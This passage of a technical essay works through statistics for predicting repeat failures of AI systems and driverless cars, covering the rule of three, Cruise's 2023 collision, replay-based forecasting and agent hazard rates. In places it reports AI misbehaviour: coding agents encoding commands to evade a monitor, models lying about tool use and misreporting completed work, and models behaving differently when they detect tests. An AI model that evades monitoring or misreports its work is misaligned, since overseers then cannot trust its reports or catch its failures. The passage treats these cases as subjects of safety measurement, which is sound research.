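This dependence on the stopping point bothers some statisticians because one failure in six months is the same evidence about the rate either way. An operator with a firm prior would ignore the stopping point, but it matters to one who uses a default prior and wants the predicted percentages to roughly match how often failures recur.

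Records can also start at a failure. A company might switch on proper logging only after its first incident, and then go six months without another. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving out the first event, because a record chosen this way always includes it. The company should therefore use k = 0 for the six months rather than k = 1.

A more serious problem is that estimating only after a failure tends to overstate the chance of another. Suppose 100 companies each run a system that fails on average once in five years. In the first six months, nine or ten of them will have a failure, and only those companies will estimate the chance of a repeat. Each will calculate a chance of at least 50% for the next six months, although the true chance is 9.5%. The argument about equal waits doesn't correct this, because it applies only if we follow every system until it fails, including the ones that take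 twenty years. An operator who can find comparable systems should include their exposure in the estimate, especially if those systems have had no failures.

### When nothing has failed yet

If k = 0, the best guess at the rate is zero, and so is the plug-in chance of a failure in any window. An operator would get the same answer after one afternoon without a failure as after ten years without one, so it is useless as an estimate.

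The upper bound is more informative. If the rate is λ, the chance of no failures during exposure E is e^(−λE). Setting this equal to 5% gives λE = −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/E. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 sessions without a failure, the upper bound is about one failure per 1,000 sessions.

Zhao and colleagues explain that the 95% describes the test: a system with a rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing no failures. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would require a prior. A prior with a = 1 happens to give the same bound. With a = 1/2, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 1.9/E.

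The predictive formula gives a usable answer when no failures have been observed (k = 0) if a is above zero. When W = E, the chance of a first failure is 29% with a = 1/2 and 50% with a = 1. With a = 0 the formula gives 0%, which Sevilla and Erdil call absurd. They recommend a = 1, but warn that it will be too pessimistic if the record is still short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait before the first failure.

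The estimate also depends heavily on the starting date. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out that anyone using the rule has to decide when to start counting. Suppose a chatbot has run for two years without a severe failure, and its current model is two months old. With a = 1, the chance of a failure next month is 4% if the count starts at the first launch and 33% if it starts at the latest model. Starting at the latest model is safer when it differs greatly from the old one. For a minor update, the true chance is probably between the two figures.

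The rule of three also gives the length of record needed to support a claim about a window. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a failure in W is below 5%, an operator needs a failure-free record 58 times as long as W. For a chance below 1%, the record must be 298 times as long. A month of failure-free use therefore supports the 5% claim only for a window of about half a day.

### How many miles are enough

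The best-known use of this calculation is for driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that their fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The required distance in miles is ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R is the probability of driving a mile without a death. At 95% confidence, this is approximately the rule of three when failures are rare, and it gives 275 million miles.

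By 2016, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

The arithmetic still holds, but fleets are now much larger. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, and at that pace it would take about two years and eight months to drive 275 million miles. The harder condition to meet now is probably keeping the software the same for that long.

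A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and it would need to be more than four times as safe for a 50% chance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 580 million.

Showing that a rate is below some limit is much easier than measuring the rate. Kalra and Paddock found that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a fatality rate near the human one to within 20%. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. The human rate was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would show a rate no higher than that.

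### OpenAI's record of internal coding agents

AI agents can build up exposure much faster than cars. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (complete runs by a coding agent) inside the company without a highest-severity alert. Its monitor did find less serious misbehaviour, including agents encoding commands to get past it.

With 20 million trajectories, a figure near the low end, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15 top-severity alerts per million trajectories, or one in about 6.7 million. That rate is very low for a single run, but OpenAI's agents make a great many runs.

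| Next window | Plug-in | a = 1/2 | a = 1 | At the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million trajectories | 0% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 14% |
| 20 million trajectories | 0% | 29% | 50% | 95% |

So even this record could not show that the next 20 million trajectories would probably pass without a top-severity alert. If the true figure had been 80 million, the bound on the rate would have been a quarter as high, and the chance of a top-severity alert in the next 20 million would have been at most 53%.

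These figures count alerts, so estimating the number of failures means allowing for those the monitor misses. OpenAI also said that less than 0.1% of its coding traffic was outside the monitoring, mainly because it came from custom or local set-ups. 0.1% of 20 million trajectories is 20,000, and agents may well be most likely to behave unusually in these less usual set-ups.

The March figures are consistent with the attack on Hugging Face four months later. They cover coding runs with the models in use at the time, and even for those runs they did not rule out one severe failure every few million runs.

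A record with no failures also doesn't show which failure will come first. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model in which AI catastrophes arrive at a constant rate and each does a random amount of damage. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined, and it argues that estimates based only on the first group are biased. It proposes writing detailed scenarios and having insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

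An operator who writes such a list should set one prior for the whole severity class and then divide the resulting chance among the kinds of failure, rather than give each kind its own default prior. Suppose the list has ten kinds of failure, none of which has happened, and the window is a tenth as long as the record. With a = 1/2 for the whole class, the chance of a failure in the window is 4.7%. If each kind gets its own a = 1/2, the exponents add up to 5 and the combined chance is 38%. The estimate rises only because the list has more items, since the system and its record are the same in both cases.

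### Cruise's estimate after one collision

Cruise had a single failure to work from, but a lot of information about how it happened. The collision of October 2, 2023 was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, according to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the collision from the car's data in an analysis that accompanied the report.

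A human-driven Nissan first hit the pedestrian in central San Francisco at about 22 miles per hour without braking. The Cruise car struck the pedestrian less than three seconds later, at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if it had reacted faster.

The car's next actions depended on several things going wrong together. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used by the collision software detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but a map error prevented the software from detecting this. The car moved off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, reaching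 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. According to Luu's notes on the investigation, the car could otherwise have moved as much as 100 feet.

According to Luu's notes, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked on the afternoon of October 3 whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, on October 24. The fleet had been covering more than a million driverless miles a month that year, according to GM Authority's *GM’s Cruise Racks Up 4 Million Driverless Miles*, so it would have covered about 0.7 million miles in those three weeks.

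Cruise could have made a rough estimate that same afternoon using only an injury count and a mileage. With one pedestrian injury in five million miles and a record that stopped at the failure, the formula gives a 12% chance of another injury in the next 0.7 million miles if a = 0, and 23% if a = 1. Both figures cover pedestrian injuries of every kind.

Cruise finished its own review on October 23 and attributed the delay to the rarity of the circumstances and the breadth of the search. Three days later, it settled on its figure of one failure every 10 million to 100 million miles and paused its driverless fleet. The recall report gives this range but not the calculation behind it. One could make such an estimate by multiplying how often the situation arises by the fraction of those cases in which the software does the wrong thing. If a pedestrian ended up low in front of a car once in 5 million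 miles, and the software pulled away in one of ten such cases, that would give one failure in 50 million miles.

Over 5 million miles, which the fleet would cover in just under five months at its 2023 pace, the chance of a repeat ranges from 1 − exp(−5/100), or about 5%, to 1 − exp(−5/10), or about 39%. If every rate in the range is equally believable on a logarithmic scale, as with a = 0, the average chance is 17%.

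The review narrowed the range of likely failure rates. Based only on the count of one failure in 5 million miles, the exact interval runs from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million, a range of more than 200 to 1. Cruise's range is 10 to 1. The best guess from the count, one per 5 million miles, lies outside Cruise's range, which is reasonable because the count includes any pedestrian injury and Cruise was estimating the rate of one particular fault.

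The collision fits the pessimistic end of the range better. The chance of at least one failure in the first 5 million miles was 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, but 5% at one per 100 million. This isn't strong evidence, since people are studying Cruise's estimate only because Cruise had the accident. Still, a planner would have been unwise to assume a rate of one per 100 million miles.

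Cruise did not describe the range as a 95% interval or give it any other confidence level. The range's limits are round powers of ten, which may come from a calculation under two sets of assumptions or from an engineer's judgement of the order of magnitude.

In Insurance Journal, Cruise described the estimate as the rate of a similar collision before the software update, so it doesn't apply to the repaired software. Cruise was also facing two federal investigations at the time, which included two incidents where its cars appeared not to yield to people in crosswalks. Even if the collision fault had occurred only once per 100 million miles, the chance of any serious pedestrian injury over the next 5 million miles could have been much higher than 5%.

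The rate per mile also depends on where the cars drive, as it did for Waymo's school-bus failures. A pedestrian is presumably more likely to end up on the ground in front of a car in central San Francisco in the evening than in a quiet suburb. Cruise was operating or testing in eight cities by then, so a rate measured mostly in one city could have been several times too high or too low for the fleet's next 5 million miles.

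## Estimating a failure rate from replayed traffic and tests

An operator about to release a new model has no record of how it fails in use, and a week after release still has only a short one. The operator can instead estimate the rate from tests. They measure failures per query, multiply by the number of queries in the window to get λW, and calculate 1 − exp(−λW) as before. Cruise similarly used simulations to estimate how often its collision fault would recur.

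Test queries usually differ from the queries a model gets in use, often because testers look for queries likely to cause failures. A model that fails on 5% of those may fail on one in a million ordinary ones. Testers can avoid this mismatch by replaying real traffic, or correct for it by reweighting their results. If the failure is too rare to appear in any test, they can extrapolate from the queries that came closest to causing it.

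### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which tests a new model on conversations that people had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
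2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions, have a language model grade every reply, and use the share that fails as the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers, the coding product and any conversation with a file attached, so the measured rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

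The model can't easily tell that replayed conversations are tests, which is an advantage because it might behave better if it knew. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional tests.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set. The team made its forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

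### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 6.7. Half of the forecasts were further off, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Replay was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests for disallowed content, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and the existing tests in 7. Three of the existing tests' six misses involved extremist content. The prompts in those tests never elicited such content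 from any of the models, so the tests predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

It is less clear that replay is worth the effort for predicting the rate itself. An operator could instead assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, that assumption has a median error of about 1.5, the same as replay, and the registered statistical test showed no overall advantage for replay. However, replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

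Two of those categories show how much the results varied:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and the old model's rate would have been a much better guess. To find the cause of the error, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the replay set-up, and for the largest errors, most of the difference remained. They calculated that with a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

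Replay is most useful for a new failure, because there is no rate from the old model to reuse. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### What an error in the rate does to the chance of a repeat

The effect of an error in λ depends on how many failures the operator expects in the window.

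| Forecast λW | Forecast chance of a failure | True rate 1.5 times lower | True rate 1.5 times higher | True rate 21 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 6.4% | 14% | 88% |
| 1 | 63% | 49% | 78% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The operator can't tell in advance whether a forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, which would rarely change a decision, or by a factor of 21, which can turn an acceptable risk into a near-certainty.

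For a rare failure, the small number of observed cases adds more uncertainty than a typical replay error. Suppose 200,000 replayed messages contain two failures and the window is 50,000 messages. The best estimate of λW, the expected number of failures in the window, is 0.5, which gives a 39% chance of at least one failure. If the replayed rate could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the chance ranges from 28% to 53%. Even with a perfect replay, the exact 95% Poisson interval for two observed failures gives a chance between 6% and 84%.

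OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit matters for severe failures because, even at a rate of 1 in 200,000, a window of a million messages has a 99% chance of at least one failure. If 200,000 replayed messages contained no failures, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a failure is below 5%, but only for windows of up to about 3,400 messages.

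Discovering a new kind of failure takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. To be almost sure of seeing ten cases, they needed an expected count of 20, or a rate of about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

### Replaying public conversations and agent runs

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less,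 and were right in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Forecast accuracy varies widely between kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, such as misreporting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so it contains few situations in which an agent could fail in these ways.

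Agents are also harder to replay with private data. A new model may run a command that the old one never ran, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the result of each command, and tried this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff. At first, when a model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original run, the matching code, past tool results and read-only access to network services. These realistic-looking results are encouraging, but they don't show that rare failures occur as often in simulation as in real use.

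### Extrapolating from near-failures

A failure that occurs once in ten million queries will probably not appear in a replay of one million. But a language model's replies are partly random, so a query that got a safe reply may still have had some chance of getting a harmful one. Testers can use these chances to estimate the risk from queries worse than any they have tried.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular query produces the failure its elicitation probability, p. They convert it into a score:

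ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and for many kinds of data its highest values follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n and solve for ψ:

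ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting back gives the elicitation probability of the worst query expected among n, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Then −log p (in base 10) falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase.

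| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The chance of a failure in the window is higher than the worst query's probability, because every other query adds some risk too. If query i has elicitation probability p_i and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_n). Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. In the example, averaging p over the whole line gives a rate of about 1.3 failures per million queries, or a 12% chance of a failure in 100,000 queries. About nine-tenths of this risk comes from queries rarer than one in a thousand, which a test of 1,000 queries would mostly have missed.

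Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by factors of thousands. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

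For aggregate risk, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20, with 1,000 test queries and windows of up to 500,000 queries. Estimates with errors that large are useful for comparing models or spotting a serious problem, but not for telling a 2% chance of a repeat from a 20% chance.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any replies. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or more replies per query and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The method can therefore work on realistic replies, but measuring probabilities by sampling takes a lot of computation.

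### When the test set lacks a kind of input

The straight line describes only the kinds of query in the test set. Suppose one prompt in 100 million uses a trick that reliably breaks the model. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion prompts in use would include about 100. The highest test scores would come from ordinary prompts, so extending the line through them would not predict failures caused by the trick. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give this example in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and point out that no forecasting method can succeed if scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones.

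They also found the problem with real prompts. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one sample of 250 test prompts and 2,050 others, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that represents future use. They fit the line to the test set, measure how badly it predicts the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

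A model could also reduce this error by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, raising the risk of the test inputs would bring it closer to the truth. In an early experiment without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising an input's risk score.

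The researchers tried this version in a game where a language model must keep a password secret. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 had about an 87% chance of containing none. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell to about an eighth of its earlier size. In a simple navigation game, it cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to avoid failures did slightly better, with a factor of 15. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that changed the model very little cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

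The training needs examples of the rare inputs or similar ones, so it can't help with a trick nobody has thought of. The experiments also used models of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly scored only the first word or so of each reply. An operator could use this approach when the same model will need many forecasts from small tests, but it hasn't yet been shown to work on the largest models.

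### Oversampling likely failures

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to cause more failures on purpose and then correct for it. Each test result gets a weight equal to how common that case is in real use divided by how common it is in the test.

Suppose a coding agent has access to a live database in 0.1% of its sessions, and the operator thinks most serious failures will happen in those sessions. The operator runs 1,000 test sessions and gives the agent access to the database in half of them.

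| Session | Share of real use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a live database | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 5 |
| No access | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 |

The estimated rate is 5 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000 sessions. Over 20,000 sessions, the chance of at least one failure is 18%. Without the weights, the operator would have estimated a rate of 1 in 200 and expected 100 failures over those 20,000 sessions. With 1,000 sessions drawn at random from real use, the operator would almost certainly have seen no failures.

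The estimate is weakest for sessions without database access, which the test undersamples. A single failure among them would have added 1.998/1,000 to the estimate, making it 200 times higher. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 500 of these sessions shows only that their failure rate is below about 0.6%. The low estimate therefore depends on the operator's belief that serious failures are very rare without database access. Oversampling helps to measure a known danger but provides little protection against dangers the operator hasn't identified.

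Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea to a model's replies rather than its inputs. They keep the query fixed and make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sample k replies from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's chance of a harmful reply as:

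(1/k) × the sum of h(x) p(x)/q(x) over the sampled replies x

Here h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write exactly that reply, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. For example, if the unsafe version would write a particular harmful reply with probability 1 in 50 and the original would write it with probability 1 in 500,000, the reply gets a weight of 0.0001.

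The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original could, or the estimate will be too low. It also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it tends to produce harmful replies that the original would hardly ever write, most of the weights will be close to zero and a few large ones will largely determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues address both problems by blending the two models and switching to the original partway through a reply.

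One study used importance sampling to estimate the probability of failure for five open models on 313 harmful requests. The estimates were similar to those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no failure.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so a customer who uses a model through a company's servers can't apply it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's replies. A tester picks out, for example, the 10% of sampled prompts that produce the worst replies, generates more prompts like those, and repeats both steps until some replies are bad enough to count as failures. Multiplying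 the fractions from each stage gives the overall failure rate. If there are three stages of 10% and 20% of the final sample fails, the rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

Eshra and colleagues used this to measure excessively long or repetitive replies from 12 models, with as few as 200 queries. They generated the prompts from random numbers instead of collecting them from users, and the results depend on the generation method. They warn that the probabilities are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the failure occurs in use. The probabilities are therefore unsuitable for the repeat formula.

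### Sampling the same prompt many times

Safety tests often send each prompt to a model only once or a few times, which can miss a large share of the prompts that sometimes cause failures. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely reply from Llama 3.1 8B to each of their 313 requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When they took 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

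Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses repeated sampling to estimate a failure rate per reply. The main comparison used 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, with 100 replies to each from every model at the least random setting. The definition of failure made a large difference:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 replies | GPT-OSS 20B, per 100,000 replies |
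|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also replies that should have been refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Repeating a prompt gives a precise failure rate for that prompt, but it doesn't add new prompts. The 9,000 replies per model cover only 90 prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 always failed, a set of 90 would have a 91% chance of containing none of those prompts, however many times the tester repeated the set.

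Small changes in a request's wording can matter as much as its topic. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%. A tester who can collect only a fixed number of replies should therefore usually use some of them to try different wordings of a request, rather than collecting more replies to the same one.

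When a prompt never fails in n samples, the tester can still put an upper limit on its failure rate. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the Clopper–Pearson interval, the equivalent of the exact Poisson interval for a fixed number of trials. With no failures, the upper limit of the 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is slightly higher than the 3/n given by the rule of three because only half of the interval's 5% error applies to the upper limit.

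The lower limit is zero, which leaves open whether the failure can happen at all. Nazeri and colleagues found a way to raise this limit. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, so its possible replies form a branching tree. Their method searches the branches most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. The true rate is at least this total, because unsearched branches can only add to it.

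They applied this to a request for bomb ingredients, using Llama 3.2 3B and counting any reply that contained certain words as harmful. At one setting, ordinary sampling found no failures and gave an upper limit of 4.9% on the failure rate. The tree search, with the same budget, gave a lower limit of about 1 in 1.7 million. If users sent that prompt a million times at that setting, the lower limit implies at least a 45% chance of one or more harmful replies.

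### When a test rate can be multiplied by query volume

Multiplying the failure rate from a test by the number of queries in the period of use gives the expected number of failures if both have the same model, settings, definition of failure and mix of queries. If the mix differs, the operator first has to reweight the test results to match the mix in the period of use.

Broadwater's prompts all came from a safety benchmark, so Gemma's rate of 5,361 harmful replies per 100,000 applies only to requests of that kind. If one real query in 10,000 resembled them and the rest produced no harmful replies, the rate would be about 5 per million queries. An operator who applied the benchmark rate to all queries would then overstate the expected number of failures 10,000-fold.

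Replayed traffic already has roughly the right mix of requests, although it may go out of date as users change what they ask. Angell and colleagues used failure rates for individual requests to accurately predict the failure rate of the worst request in a larger set. But they drew both sets at random from the same 7,725 rewordings, and the larger set was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one, so the result does not show that the method would work on a million queries from real users.

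Broadwater presents the multiplication as an approximation that assumes independent replies. As with the fifteen software flaws earlier, that assumption affects the chance of at least one failure but not the expected number of failures. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do. In 10,000 queries, the expected number of failures is one. If every query uses a different prompt, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If users instead send 100 prompts 100 times each, the expected number is still one, but the chance of at least one failure is only 1%.

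## Whether an agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of queries assumes that every query carries the same risk. That assumption is doubtful for an AI agent that works for hours on one task, because each step depends on the steps before it. The operator therefore needs to track both the time since the current task or conversation began and calendar time, over which users, attackers and software versions change. Time within a task matters most when the deployment window consists of a few long runs.

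Suppose 5% of an agent's one-hour runs fail, and the operator needs eight hours of work. Eight separate one-hour runs have a 34% chance of at least one failure. A single eight-hour run has the same chance only if the hazard stays constant throughout the run.

### The half-life model

METR tests agents on tasks of different lengths, where a task's length is the time a human needs to do it. An agent's 50% horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of these human-minutes. The 50% horizon, T50, is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay:

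P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and one in sixteen of its four-hour tasks, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

By the same formula, the horizon for any other success rate q is T50 × ln(q)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50% and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to a third, given the noise in the data.

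A constant hazard would make sense if a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. It would also suggest that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Ord found that the constant-hazard model fitted about as well as METR's curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one.

A constant hazard fit the human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. For twelve-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, a constant hazard would predict a success rate of 0.4%, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the average may combine people of very different ability.

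### Fitting a hazard that can rise or fall

The Weibull curve lets the hazard change by adding a shape parameter, k:

P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s is the task length at which the success rate is 37%. The hazard at time t is (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1), so each doubling of t multiplies it by 2^(k−1). If k is 1, the hazard is constant, which gives the half-life model. If k is 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% with each doubling, and if k is 1.5, it rises by 41%.

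The shape makes a large difference to the operator who knows only that 5% of one-hour runs fail:

| Shape, k | Chance that an eight-hour run fails |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 1.5 | 69% |

In January 2026, a reanalysis of METR's data fitted Weibull curves and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which means that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate.

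For a given 50% horizon, a lower shape parameter means more success on very long tasks and less on very short ones. If an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours, its 99% horizon is about nine minutes under a constant hazard but only about 30 seconds with a shape of 0.6. METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but calls the 99% horizon deeply uncertain, though operators who care about rare failures need this part of the curve.

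### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

A horizon curve uses only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the estimated hazard comes from comparing short tasks with longer ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that this comparison cannot establish that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 failures an hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1.0. The average hazard starts at 0.55. Runs on hard tasks soon fail, so the runs that remain are increasingly on easy tasks:

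| Hours | Runs without a failure so far | Share of these on hard tasks | Average hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 64% | 29% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 48% | 14% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 40% | 6% | 0.16 |

The average hazard falls by more than two-thirds in three hours, although no task's hazard changes. The decline therefore does not mean that a given run becomes safer as it goes on. A six-hour run has a 45% chance of failing if the task is easy and a 99.8% chance if it is hard, so the average of 72% is a poor estimate for either kind of task.

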